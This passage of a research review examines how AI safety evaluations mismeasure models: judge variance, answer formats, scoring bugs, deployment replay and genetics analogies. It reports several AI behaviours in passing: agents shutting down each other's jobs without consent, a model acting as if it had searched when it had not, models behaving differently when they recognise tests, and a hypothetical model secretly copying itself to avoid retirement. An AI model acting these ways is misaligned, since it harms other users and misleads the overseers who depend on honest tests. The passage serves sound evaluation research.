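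The likely mechanism is diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams on the sepsis task less often tested the finished software, noticed missed cases or tried to fix them. Accounting for these three steps reduces the average gap from 24 points to 4 in that task, but only from 12 to 10 in the recommender task. Every team consisted of copies of one model, so separating how a model responds to being in a team from how good its teammates are would require mixed teams.

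Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, used newer models from three companies to study agents that each serve a different user. In one environment, patients needed urgent appointments at a fully booked clinic. Success meant booking the urgent patient in time and rebooking the patient who had to move. Either one agent handled all the callers or each caller had a separate agent. In half the scenarios, the facts about a patient's condition arrived over several calls instead of one. The table gives success rates in percent.

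| Model | One agent, several calls | Team, several calls | One agent, one call | Team, one call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.6 | 56.9 | 96.8 | 92.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 84.6 | 70.2 | 83.3 | 71.1 |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 76.3 | 67.9 | 92.1 | 82.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 70.2 | 44.9 | 89.9 | 89.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.6 | 44.8 | 88.7 | 85.2 |

Every model did worse as a team than as a single agent, but by very different amounts. When the facts arrived over several calls, GPT-5.6 Sol was the best single agent, but its team came third, behind the Opus 5 and Qwen teams. When the facts arrived in one call, the GPT-5.6 Sol team was the best and the Opus 5 team was the worst. The gap between single agent and team therefore depends on both the model and how the information arrives. Adding three instructions, including one to book patients before ending the call, reversed the gap for Opus 5, raising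 its team's success rate over all the scenarios from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the single agent's 84.3%.

Some unsafe behavior can occur only in a group, so testing agents alone cannot reveal how models differ in it. In another environment, agents shared a limited computing budget and could stop or shrink each other's jobs. Agents running on GPT and Qwen models did this without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per episode, depending on the model. Sonnet 5 agents did it 0.59 times per episode, and Opus 5 agents never did. These counts depend on Claude Sonnet 5's judgments of whether consent had been given, which Paliskara and colleagues did not check against human judgments.

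Groups of agents can also fail in the same way whichever model they run on. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents had to split between two services to complete eight jobs. Groups left capacity unused with all five models tested. Giving each agent a different random number reduced the loss. With GPT and Gemini models, the agents chose each service about equally often whether they all saw the same number or different ones, but the groups' results differed markedly. How often a single agent makes each choice would not have predicted that difference, because the outcome depended on whether the agents made the same choice at the same time.

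## Judges, question formats and other sources of measurement variance

Paliskara and colleagues used a language model to judge whether one agent had interfered with another without consent. Most safety scores depend on which questions or tasks are included (the items), whether the model picks from a list or answers freely, who judges the answers, and by what rule. If these choices differ between cells, their effects can be mistaken for a context effect or a model-by-context interaction.

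Suppose model A acts unsafely in 20% of runs and model B in 40%, in each of two contexts. The judge for context 1 detects 90% of unsafe actions, and the judge for context 2 detects only half. The recorded rates are 18% and 36% in context 1 but 10% and 20% in context 2. Between contexts, the average seems to fall from 27% to 15%, and the gap between the models from 18 points to 10, although neither model changed its behavior. Using the same judge in both contexts would not necessarily help, because it might detect most unsafe actions in short chats but miss many in long agent transcripts.

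False alarms distort comparisons between models more when unsafe actions are rare. If two models' true rates are 0.2% and 1%, a judge that catches 90% of unsafe actions but also flags 2% of safe ones will record about 2.2% and 2.9%, shrinking a fivefold difference to about 1.3-fold.

Geneticists know this problem from questionnaires. *Bias in Gene-by-Environment Interaction Effects with Sum Scores* analyzes well-being scales on which many people score near the maximum. Because of this ceiling effect, summing the answers produced a strong but false gene-environment interaction, which was largest for the scale with the most skewed scores. Large samples do not prevent such errors. *Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests* warns that very large genetic studies have enough power to detect subtle technical artifacts. The same is true of an AI evaluation with 100,000 runs.

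### Multiple-choice and open-ended questions

In a side experiment, *Safety Under Scaffolding* gave five models the same questions with and without answer options. Without options, the share of safe answers was about 5 points higher on social bias, 6 on truthfulness and 20 on sycophancy. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the models scored 9 points lower without options, partly because a few of the open-ended questions still referred to the missing options.

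The sycophancy results show how much the format can matter. The table gives the percentage of answers in which the model did not give in to the user.

| Model | Multiple choice | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 57.1 | 60.0 |
| Opus 4.6 | 42.1 | 75.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 32.1 | 48.6 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 22.1 | 53.6 |
| Llama 4 | 15.0 | 29.3 |

A two-way analysis of these ten rates gives variance components of 44% for models, 39% for format and 17% for the interaction, which also includes noise. If an evaluator tested the models in chat with multiple-choice questions and as agents with open-ended ones, the 39% from format would look like an effect of moving from chat to agent.

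GPT-5.2 leads Opus by 15 points in one format and trails it by 15 in the other. Both differences are large enough for the Gail–Simon test, even counting only the 70 distinct questions. But with direct calls, Opus led GPT-5.2 on the main experiment's 500 multiple-choice questions, so the choice of questions may also have changed which model led.

The two formats also differ in scoring. Software extracted the letter from each multiple-choice answer, while the language model Gemini 3 Flash judged the open-ended ones. A lenient judge would widen the gap between formats even if the models' opinions stayed the same. Having the same judge score both sets of answers would help separate the effect of scoring from a change in opinion.

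### Scoring rules

An earlier version of *Safety Under Scaffolding* used keywords to identify refusals. Gringras later replaced the keywords with a language-model judge and compared the two methods on 11,622 responses. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was only 0.35, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

The keyword classifier would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings. DeepSeek's score on borderline requests fell by 14.2 points when scored by the classifier but rose by 3.6 when scored by the judge. The classifier flagged leaked information in the intermediate steps of 160 out of 407 cases, while the judge flagged it in only 18. The fifth finding, a fall in unnecessary refusals under map-reduce (the scaffold that splits a question into parts), held up.

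Keyword classifiers can misclassify long agent reasoning as partial compliance. Scaffolds tend to produce more of this reasoning than direct calls, so the errors are concentrated in scaffolded cells, where they look like an effect of the scaffold.

A parsing bug caused a similar problem in a small comparison of commercial agent frameworks. The scoring software searched each answer for a single capital letter. When an answer began "I can determine that", the software recorded "I" as the chosen option. Answers from OpenAI's Agents SDK averaged 765 characters and often triggered the error, while those from CrewAI were typically just the letter. On factual questions about AI, the frameworks appeared to differ by 48 points. After Gringras fixed the bug, the gap was 15 points, which he also attributes to formatting.

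### How much depends on the judge

In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) studied AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, which funded the work. Three language models judged 141 responses from Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek V3.1 and Grok 4.1 Fast. Differences between judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance, differences between items for 20.8%, item-by-judge interaction for 16.7%, and differences in how judges responded to the wording of their instructions for 12.4%.

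By contrast, *When No Benchmark Exists* (Gautam, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) found that the tested model was the largest factor. The study tested versions of Qwen3.5 on eight Norwegian scenarios, with one language model (the auditor) playing the user and another judging the conversation. The effect sizes were 0.52 for the tested model, 0.28 for the auditor and 0.25 for the judge.

The two sets of figures measure different things. Messing's percentages are shares of the variance in the benchmark's average score. Averaging over 141 items divides the item variance by 141, but averaging over three judges divides the judge variance by only three. Messing's figures imply that, in a single rating, item variance was at least 20 times judge variance. *CyclicJudge* (2026) reports the same pattern on MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability. Scenarios were the largest source of variance in single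 scores, but judges accounted for more than 94% of the variance in the benchmark result under the default setup.

Gautam and colleagues used partial eta-squared, which divides a factor's sum of squares by that sum plus the residual sum of squares. The denominator excludes the other factors, so the values can add up to more than 1, as they do here. As shares of the total variation, they are roughly 38% for the tested model, 14% for the auditor and 12% for the judge.

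The results also depend on which models are tested. Half of the models that Gautam and colleagues tested were variants with their refusal behavior removed, which makes large differences in safety almost certain. Among the unmodified models, the values were 0.86 for the tested model and 0.69 for the judge. The model was still the largest factor, but these models ranged from 4 to 35 billion parameters. The responses in Messing's study came from four leading models and were safe 94% of the time, which left little room for differences between the models. That analysis also treats each response as an item and has no separate term for the tested model, so any difference between the four models is part of the item share.

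Neither result shows how much judges affect a comparison between models. If a judge is equally strict with every model, that strictness cancels out of the comparison, as a context effect does. Model-by-judge interaction does not cancel, and neither study estimates it separately. Messing's analysis includes it in the item-by-judge interaction, and the other study includes it in the residual.

The auditor has a different kind of influence because it writes the user's messages, which are part of the tested model's context. When GPT-5 played the user, it pushed so hard that the unmodified models actually changed their behavior, and their scores bunched together.

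### Disagreement that repetition cannot fix

Rerunning a judge removes little of the disagreement between judges. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, the standard deviation between three judges was 2 to 4 times that between repeated runs of one judge. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) found about 13 times as much variance between judges as within them.

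More items cannot fix the problem either. Messing compared models using thousands of matches from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. With 100 matches, a 95% confidence interval based on one judge and one wording had reasonable coverage. With 2,000 matches, it contained the average over all judges and wordings only 78% of the time, because the extra data had narrowed the interval around the result from that one judge and wording.

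Judges may also disagree more in some cells than in others. According to *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), agreement depends on the criterion, the type of harm and the language. A difference in a model's measured safety between two languages could therefore reflect how well the judge handles each language.

Some judges favor their own answers, which is a model-by-judge interaction. After adjusting for quality, *Play Favorites* (2025) found this bias in GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, almost none in two weaker Claude models, and a bias against its own answers in Llama 3 8B. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark with newer models, found no strong tendency for judges to favor their own model family. It is therefore worth testing for self-preference rather than assuming it. Style can have a similar effect without self-preference.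 *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that refusals often have a different format from other answers, so a judge that rewards headings and bullet points may score refusals differently for that reason alone.

Judges can also be too weak for the task. Gautam and colleagues compared several judges' ratings with GPT-5's. The smallest judge, with 4 billion parameters, passed or rated as low severity 44% of the cases that GPT-5 rated as high or critical. For the judges with 35 and 122 billion parameters, the figure was about 10%. GPT-5 did this in 4% of cases when it rated the same conversations again.

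### What the judge knows about the user

Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro for health and financial advice without describing the user. OpenAI's o3 then rated each response's safety on a scale from 1 to 7, first for a generic user and then for particular people whose profiles covered 14 factors, such as income and debt. The same responses scored around 5 ("safe") for a generic user, 5 to 6 for users with low vulnerability, and around 3 ("somewhat unsafe") for highly vulnerable users.

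The models never received the profiles, so the two-point drop cannot come from a change in their behavior. Whether the generic rating is wrong depends on what the evaluator wants to measure.

To estimate harm to users, a judge needs the user's profile as well as the model's advice, because advice to fast for a day may be harmless for most people but dangerous for someone who takes insulin. If the aim is instead to measure how well a model acts on what it knows, a judge who sees the profile may blame the model for failing to consider facts it was never given. The model may still be at fault, because a careful adviser would ask about diabetes or at least mention it. An evaluator could score this separately by checking whether the model asked for the information that would have changed its advice.

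In a second experiment, Kempermann and colleagues added as many as five facts about the user to the question. The ratings for highly vulnerable users rose to almost 4 but stayed about a point below the generic ratings. This experiment is better evidence about the models' behavior because the models could now adapt their advice. But the judge still had more information than the models, which may explain part of the remaining gap.

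Giving a judge a user profile can also introduce error. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) used real conversations from four countries and gave one version of its judge a profile of each user. The instructions allowed this judge to score a response one point lower for highly vulnerable users and one point higher for those with strong resources. Identical advice could therefore receive scores two points apart for the two groups, even if it was no riskier for one than for the other. An evaluator could test for this by adding vulnerabilities to the profile that are irrelevant to the question, which should not change the score.

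Kempermann and colleagues did not check o3's ratings against experts' ratings, so the size of the drop is uncertain. But the pattern was similar for all three models, which suggests that the profiles changed the level of the scores much more than they changed the differences between models. A buyer comparing the three might reach the same conclusion with or without the profiles, but a hospital deciding whether any of them is safe enough for its patients might not.

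### Designing the measurement

In the most informative design, every judge scores responses from every model in every context. The evaluator can then estimate model-by-judge and context-by-judge interactions instead of mistaking them for behavior. A sample of responses from each model-context pair may be enough. For AILuminate, Messing projects that three judges with three wordings of their instructions would reduce the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost of one judge with one wording. Five wordings and eight repeats would reduce it by only another 5%, at 120 times the cost.

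*CyclicJudge* suggests the cheaper method of assigning judges in rotation so that strict and lenient ones balance out. In a crossed experiment, the same judge should score every model's response to a given item, and each judge should score the same share of every context. Otherwise the rotation could create differences between cells.

Several judges can still make the same mistake, so some responses need human labels. In *CAREBench*, a weighted panel of three judges reached a kappa of only 0.55 with human annotators. A single fixed judge, like the one AILuminate now uses, makes scores easier to reproduce but may only hide the disagreement. The labels should cover every cell, because a judge with high overall accuracy may do badly in one of them.

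All cells should also use the same answer format, judge instructions and rule for handling unreadable answers. But a uniform rule can still disadvantage one model. Llama 4 often reasons at length before it answers, so software can record an option mentioned along the way as the final choice. When Gringras changed the software to take the last valid answer, Llama's accuracy on one set of bias questions rose from 76.7% to 93.0%, while the other models' scores hardly changed.

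Statistical checks may not reveal such errors. Gringras reran his main analyses under hundreds of combinations of choices, such as which models to include, but found the parsing bug only by reading the raw answers. He also found, in the same way, that the software had left the answer options out of the prompt for the bias questions under the commercial frameworks. As a result, no model under those frameworks ever chose "unknown", and bias appeared to have increased dramatically. An evaluator should therefore read some complete prompts and answers from every cell, starting with the cells that have unusually high or low scores.

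## What deployment data and variance shares cannot establish

Even when scored by a perfect judge, deployment records are not equivalent to a crossed experiment, in which researchers decide which model runs in which context. In deployment, customers choose a model for the work they have in mind, and providers add their own system prompts and filters, so some models run in certain contexts much more often than other models do.

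Geneticists call this gene–environment correlation and distinguish three forms. In the passive form, parents supply both the genes and the home, much as an AI company supplies both the weights and the default system prompt. In the evocative form, other people react to a person's inherited traits, as users react to a model, for example by rephrasing a request after a refusal. In the active form, people seek out surroundings that suit them, and an agent that edits its own instructions similarly shapes the context in which it later runs. Interaction is separate from this correlation because it concerns how a model responds to a context, not how often that context occurs.

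This correlation can make the safer model look more dangerous, as in the invented figures below.

| Model | Unsafe, routine requests | Unsafe, hard requests | Hard requests in its traffic | Unsafe, all traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 10% | 80% | 8.2% |
| B | 2% | 15% | 10% | 3.3% |

Model A is safer with both kinds of request, but its overall rate is 2.5 times B's because customers choose it for risky work. If half of each model's requests were hard, the rates would be 5.5% for A and 8.5% for B.

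An analyst who knows which requests were hard can make this correction from the logs, but unrecorded differences remain. For example, A's hard requests may be harder than B's. The correction can also remove part of a model's own effect. If B's careless answers lead users to make riskier requests, comparing the models only on equally risky requests hides harm that B caused. Lu and Bourrat (2022), in *On the causal interpretation of heritability from a structural causal modeling perspective*, show that the right way to calculate heritability depends on why genes and environments are correlated, which cannot be determined from the measurements alone.

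People also disagree about whom to blame in such cases. Egeland (2023), in *Heritability and Etiology*, recounts a thought experiment about a society that denies red-haired children an education. Genes for red hair would then predict low test scores, although most people would blame the discrimination. *Heritability and causal reasoning* argues that ideas of agency and blame influence such judgments. Similarly, a model with a reputation for permissiveness may attract harmful requests. A company swapping models in a fixed workflow can ignore this effect, but a regulator assessing a public release probably should not.

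### Replaying the same traffic

Evaluators can remove the correlation between model and context by giving every model the same requests. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues did this at OpenAI with real ChatGPT conversations in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (June 2026). They cut each conversation after a user's message and had a new model write the next reply, which GPT-5 Thinking then checked for problems such as fabricated facts. The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments of GPT-5-series models. If models A and B in the example received the same conversations, the comparison would correctly show that A is safer.

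The researchers used conversations from GPT-5.2's deployment to forecast how GPT-5.4 would behave, then examined two sources of error. The first was that GPT-5.4's users might start different conversations. When the researchers ran GPT-5.4 on both sets of conversations with the same software, the rates of misbehavior differed by a factor of about 2.5 at most. The largest errors came from the second source, which was that the replay software did not fully match the real product. For example, GPT-5.4 sometimes used its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases of this per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2.

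So the change in traffic mattered less than the mismatch in software. But GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were successive versions of one product, and many users presumably moved from one to the other. The customers of rival companies may differ from each other much more.

When the rate of a type of disallowed content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for tests built from deliberately difficult prompts. For GPT-5.4, however, replay did no better overall than assuming that GPT-5.2's rates would stay the same. That assumption was hard to beat because many of the rates had hardly changed.

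The same data show why comparing logs from before and after a model release is unreliable. Rates of misbehavior often varied more during one model's deployment than between successive models. OpenAI also updated system prompts and made other adjustments during these periods, so a change in the logs may not come from the new weights.

Replay is also limited because the new model continues a conversation in which another model wrote the earlier replies. The new model writes only one reply, so the method misses any effect that reply would have had on the user. In preliminary tests, Williams and colleagues found no clear benefit from simulating more turns.

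Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the method to other companies' models. They sent the same 10,000 prompts to 15 models from four laboratories, using prompts from WildChat, a public collection of users' conversations with older ChatGPT models in 2023 and 2024. This design crosses models with real requests, so customers' choice of model no longer affects the comparison.

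For five OpenAI models, the researchers also compared results from about 100,000 WildChat conversations with private production data. They used each dataset to rank the models on each type of misbehavior. The two rankings had an average correlation of 0.57, so roughly three pairs of models in ten changed places. Some of this disagreement may come from the production data, since each model had served different users at a different time. The forecasts were much worse for problems tied to agentic work, such as lying about tools, probably because WildChat consists mostly of short chats.

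An OpenAI model judged all 15 models and may have favored those made by OpenAI. Replacing the judge with o3, another OpenAI model, hardly changed the ranking, but the two judges could share a bias.

### Lewontin's objection

Crossing and replay remove the correlation between models and contexts, but they don't settle what a variance share means. The geneticist Richard Lewontin raised this problem in 1974, during a dispute over the heritability of IQ. His essay *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (reprinted as Lewontin, 2006) compares two ways of building a wall. If two men both lay bricks, we can count each man's bricks. If one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it makes no sense to ask how much of the wall each man built. Similarly, when DeepSeek V4.1 Flash takes a harmful action with Alt's simulated robot arm, no percentage of that action belongs to the model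 or to the simulator.

Researchers therefore ask about variation, such as how much of the variation in outcomes is associated with differences between models. Lewontin replies that this is a different question, whose answer depends on which genotypes and environments are present. As with the two cattle breeds, reaction norms that cross can show a strong genotype effect and almost no interaction in one part of the range of environments, but the opposite over the full range.

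A variance share also does not show how much the variance would fall if the differences disappeared. Lu and Bourrat give an invented example in which genotype accounts for 50.3% of the variance in plant height. The variance would fall by 66.4% if every plant had the first genotype and by 34.2% if every plant had the second.

Alt's benchmark shows the same effect with real models. The 36 rates, from six models in six settings, have a variance of 680 squared percentage points, and models account for 57% of it. If only one model were in use, the variance over the six settings would change as follows.

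| Only model in use | Remaining variance | Change |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 8 | −99% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 14 | −98% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 40 | −94% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 361 | −47% |
| Kimi K3 | 541 | −21% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 803 | +18% |

The six changes average −57%, but none is close to that figure. Switching everyone to DeepSeek would remove all differences between models but increase the total variance, because DeepSeek responds so strongly to the setting.

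Lewontin allows one exception, when the reaction norms are parallel, in which case the remaining variance is the same whichever genotype replaces the others. But a small measured interaction does not prove that the norms are parallel, since they may diverge in environments that were not studied, as happens with cryptic genetic variation.

### What a crossed experiment can identify

Lewontin concluded that researchers should stop trying to estimate these shares. Egeland answers that a relationship can be causal even if it holds only locally. We know that too much sugar contributes to diabetes, though we haven't studied every possible environment, and that an extra copy of chromosome 21 lowers IQ, though we don't understand the full mechanism. Neither side can settle by argument alone whether a result carries over to another population, which requires further research.

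Randomization strengthens this reply. *Building causal knowledge in behavior genetics* compares genetic differences within families to randomized trials, since chance decides which of the parents' gene variants each child receives. AI evaluators can go further and assign any model to any context. For example, replacing DeepSeek with GPT-6.1 Sol lowers the rate of harmful episodes by 79 points in Alt's simulator but makes almost no difference in the chat about an imagined robot. These differences estimate the effect of the replacement on Alt's eleven tasks without requiring parallel reaction norms.

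Both sides are therefore right, because a difference between two cells of a crossed experiment can be a causal effect even though the 57% does not measure the strength of any cause.

Egeland's defense of the shares themselves also excludes cases with large interactions or strong gene–environment correlation. That may be reasonable for many human traits, since researchers have replicated few large gene–environment interactions. It is much less reasonable for AI, because in the crossed safety experiments described earlier, the interaction made up 24% of the variance between models and scaffolds in *HarnessRisk*, 28% in Alt's benchmark and 61% in *Propensity Inference*. Lewontin's objection is therefore a bigger problem for variance shares in AI than in human traits, although AI evaluators can also avoid it more easily by reporting the result for each combination of model and scaffold.

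Even when we know that replacing a model caused a change in behavior, we don't know what about the model was responsible. Taylor (2006), in *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*, criticizes Lewontin for blurring the distinction between effects and measurable factors. Showing that two crop varieties yield differently in two locations is much easier than finding the genes and soil conditions responsible. Replacing DeepSeek with GPT-6.1 Sol likewise changes the size, training data and safety training at once. To find out which of these matters, a developer would have to compare versions of one model that differ in a single training step.

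### High shares and changeable behavior

A highly heritable trait can still be changed. Lewontin points out that a trait can have a heritability of 1.0 in one population and yet change completely after a simple change in the environment. This is why some inherited metabolic disorders can be treated.

The study of agents with folders of public-service records provides an AI example. With open-ended prompts, models accounted for 94% of the variance in how often agents produced something in the sandbox and in the folders. That figure does not establish that productivity is a fixed property of each model, because it covers only runs with open-ended prompts. When the researchers asked for a short summary, the share of runs in the folders that produced something rose from 18.7% to 86.0%.

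Adding a single model or context to the experiment can also change every share. The earlier worked example had three models and three contexts, with unsafe-action rates from 10% to 50%. The table shows how the shares of the sum of squares change after adding either a model with a 90% rate in every context or a context with a 90% rate for every model.

| Experiment | Models | Contexts | Interaction |
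|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 37.5% | 37.5% | 25% |
| One very unsafe model added | 90% | 5% | 6% |
| One extreme context added | 5% | 90% | 6% |

The original nine rates are the same in all three rows, so a buyer choosing between the original models for the original contexts learns nothing new from the additions. But the model share is 90% in one version and 5% in another. An evaluator could get either figure by choosing what to add, even without meaning to mislead anyone.

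### Related models

The models in a study are not a random sample either. Researchers test models that are well known, available and affordable, and many of these are closely related. Of the 23 models in *Propensity Inference*, nine are from OpenAI, eight from Anthropic, three from Google and three from Meta. Two of the Google models are Gemini 2.5 Pro and a preview version of it.

A formula gives a rough idea of how many independent cases such a panel contains. Suppose that the responses of two models from the same company to some change of context correlate at ρ, and that models from different companies are independent. For the average response, the number of independent models that would be equally informative is

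*n*² / [*n* + ρ × Σ*m*(*m* − 1)],

where *n* is the total number of models and *m* is the number from each company. For these 23 models, the formula gives 529 / (23 + 140ρ). That is about 10 models if ρ is 0.2 and about 6 if ρ is 0.5. The true number could be lower still, because different companies train on much of the same public text.

Nobody has measured ρ for these models, but Järviniemi and colleagues found that the effect of filler content was similar among models from the same company. Shared ancestry also makes trends hard to interpret. Three of the six most capable models in the study are Anthropic's, and the Claude 4.5 models reacted by far the most strongly to goal conflict. The apparent effect of capability may therefore partly reflect how Anthropic trains its models. Repeating the analysis with each company left out in turn would help check this.

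However, models with shared ancestry do not always behave similarly. In the study of AI preferences mentioned earlier, two models with the same base weights had almost unrelated preferences, although one of them often gave unusable answers. Evaluators should therefore estimate how similar related models are instead of assuming it from their ancestry.

Shared training data may include the tests themselves. Some researchers suspect that models have learned to behave differently in the presence of the tag SCRATCHPAD_REASONING, which appears in many published alignment experiments. Järviniemi and colleagues varied the tag at random and found a small effect in the most capable quarter of their models. The effect is too small to matter much by itself, but it is consistent with the idea that models can learn cues from earlier safety research.

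### Models that recognize tests

If a model behaves differently when it suspects a test, being tested is itself a context. When models differ in how often they notice tests or how they react to them, the change in behavior between tests and real use varies by model, which is a model-by-context interaction. An ordinary crossed experiment cannot detect this interaction because all of its contexts are tests.

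Suppose two models each act unsafely in 1% of runs when they recognize a test. When they don't, model A acts unsafely in 10% of runs and model B in 6%. If A recognizes 80% of tests and B only 20%, their measured rates are 2.8% and 5.0%. A looks safer in testing even though it acts unsafely more often in use, and running more tests of the same kind would make the wrong ranking look more certain.

There is good evidence that ordinary tests are easy to recognize. Williams and colleagues showed complete records of GPT-5.2 runs to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each came from a test. For each group of traditional evaluations, the copy labeled at least 98.9% of runs as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. It often relied on obvious cues such as exam-style questions.

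This measures whether GPT-5.2 can tell when asked, not whether it notices while working. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 mentioned being in an alignment test in 26.8% of runs in a set of evaluations for scheming, 1.2% of runs in a set for reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored), and 0.018% of real conversations. It may have noticed more often without writing it down. These results all come from one model, so they do not show how much models differ.

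*Propensity Inference* has some evidence on such differences. Among the models whose reasoning the researchers could read consistently, the newest Claude models most often mentioned being tested. Features of the environment also changed how often the Claude 4.5 models mentioned it. A goal conflict at most doubled the odds of a mention, and cues about oversight and about whether the action would work had effects of similar size.

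When a goal conflict changes a Claude model's behavior, part of the change may be a response to the conflict and part to the model's suspicion that it is being tested. Varying the conflict at random cannot separate the two, because the conflict causes the suspicion. The experiment's main results may therefore combine both effects.

The direction of the error is also uncertain. A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better, or it may treat an artificial scenario as fiction and play the villain. Researchers at OpenAI concluded in March 2026 that awareness of being tested had already influenced the results of alignment evaluations.

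Replaying real traffic largely avoids the problem in chat, but agents are harder to replay because their tools depend on files and services that change. Williams and colleagues had a language model simulate the tools' responses and tested it on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. A second model compared a real and a simulated continuation of each session and tried to pick the real one. It chose wrong in 11.6% of cases at first. This rose to 49.5%, about what random guessing would produce, after the researchers gave the simulator the original session, the matching code, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services.

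Realistic traffic contains few emergencies. A replay of one million conversations will probably miss a catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million. Evaluators still need artificial scenarios for such cases, and models can detect these tests most easily.

### Questionnaires and agents

Many safety tests describe a situation and ask the model what it would do, rather than placing the model in that situation. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that the answers are poor evidence of how agents built on the same model will behave. In one of their examples, a questionnaire explains that a company will retire the model tomorrow and asks whether it would secretly copy itself. A real agent might instead receive a stream of lunch plans, a fire safety policy and an email about a software update. It would have to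 work out that the email concerned its own replacement, and nobody would offer copying as an option.

An agent also acts through many small steps, sees the results and adjusts, while its scaffold supplies memory and prompts it to plan. A questionnaire usually ends after one answer. Relying on that answer also means assuming that the model can predict its own behavior and will report it accurately.

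As evidence, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite experiments in which models that usually refused harmful requests in chat often carried them out when acting as agents. In another experiment, standard safety training made a misaligned model behave well in chat but not in agentic tasks. They call the evidence preliminary and regard the question as open.

Their argument claims both that questionnaires give the wrong rates for agents and that they rank models wrongly, and these claims need different evidence. If every model is 20 points less safe as an agent, a questionnaire gives the wrong rates but the right ranking, because the difference is a context effect. Only an interaction between model and context can make the ranking wrong. Most of the experiments they cite show that models behave worse as agents, so a questionnaire can't prove that an agent is safe, but it might still identify the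 safer of two models.

In Alt's benchmark, which tests the ranking directly, the correlation between chat and simulator was only 0.45. This supports Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, but an estimate from six models is too uncertain to show how well chat answers predict the ranking of agents in general.

Sheahan and Carroll found much closer agreement between two other methods. For 11 models, the ranking from single replies to WildChat prompts had a correlation of 0.97 with the ranking from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in long artificial conversations. Ordinary chat might reveal a general tendency toward safe behavior, or Petri's overall score may depend mostly on common faults such as making things up, in which case the agreement is weak evidence about rare and serious actions. Neither method tested the models on real work as agents, so the high correlation cannot establish that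 either one predicts how they behave in such work.

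## How many contexts a safety evaluation needs

No evaluation can test a model in every setting where people will use it. The number of settings an evaluation has to cover depends on how strongly models interact with context, so researchers can use the variance components from one experiment to help plan the next. Psychologists who study test reliability call this planning step a decision study.

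In the earlier worked example, with three models and three contexts, the model component was 66.7. The interaction component was 100, including the noise left after 50 runs per cell. With *k* sampled contexts, the reliability of differences between models is

G = 66.7 / (66.7 + 100/*k*).

G reaches 0.8 with 6 contexts and 0.9 with 14.

More runs per cell cannot replace more contexts, because they reduce only the noise. With three contexts, even an unlimited number of runs would give a G of only 0.76. The table shows the result of dividing 300 runs per model in different ways.

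| Contexts | Runs in each | G |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 100 | 0.71 |
| 6 | 50 | 0.80 |
| 30 | 10 | 0.89 |
| 300 | 1 | 0.91 |

If new contexts were free, every run should use a new one. In practice someone has to write each scenario, build its tools and check the scoring. The most economical number of runs per context is

√[V(noise)/V(interaction) × cost of a new context/cost of running every model once].

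In the example, this is about 18 runs if adding a context takes as many resources as 10 runs of every model, and about 56 if it takes as many as 100.

The number of contexts needed also depends on the decision. To judge each model's overall rate rather than the differences between models, an evaluator needs the absolute coefficient, which counts the context effect as error. It reaches 0.8 with 10 contexts and 0.9 with 23. If models A and B really differ by 10 points, an evaluator needs about 16 contexts for an 80% chance of finding a significant difference, slightly more than the 14 that give a G of 0.9.

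With three models and three contexts, the 95% interval for the number of contexts needed to reach 0.8 starts at one and has no upper limit, because the data are compatible with no average difference between the models. A pilot study this small can show that context matters, but it cannot give a useful estimate of how many contexts are needed.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* has the same difficulty. It estimated G at 0.251 with 4 scaffolds and 4 benchmarks, and the projection for 8 scaffolds and 12 benchmarks is 0.51. Most of the gain comes from adding benchmarks, because model-by-benchmark interaction was the largest source of error. At that rate, reaching 0.8 would take at least about 45 benchmarks. But the original estimate was very uncertain (G exceeded 0.70 in 18.4% of the resampled datasets), so the true requirement could be far lower or impossible to meet.

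### Defining the target population

These calculations treat the tested contexts as a random sample of the contexts that matter, so ten versions of one email task don't count as ten contexts. Kishore similarly warns that near-identical paraphrases of a prompt conceal how much the wording matters.

Plant breeders start from the places and seasons in which farmers will grow the crop. They call this full set, with the frequency of each, the target population of environments. Three years of trials may include two droughts by chance, so breeders can use decades of weather records to estimate how often each type of season occurs and weight the trial results to match.

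The AI counterpart is the target population of contexts, meaning all the deployment settings an evaluation should cover and how often each occurs. These frequencies can change which model looks safer. In the worked example, B acts unsafely in 30% of runs and C in 40% when the three contexts count equally. If contexts 1, 2 and 3 make up 10%, 20% and 70% of actual use, both models act unsafely in 41% of runs.

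To set such weights, an evaluator would need a sample of real sessions that records at least:

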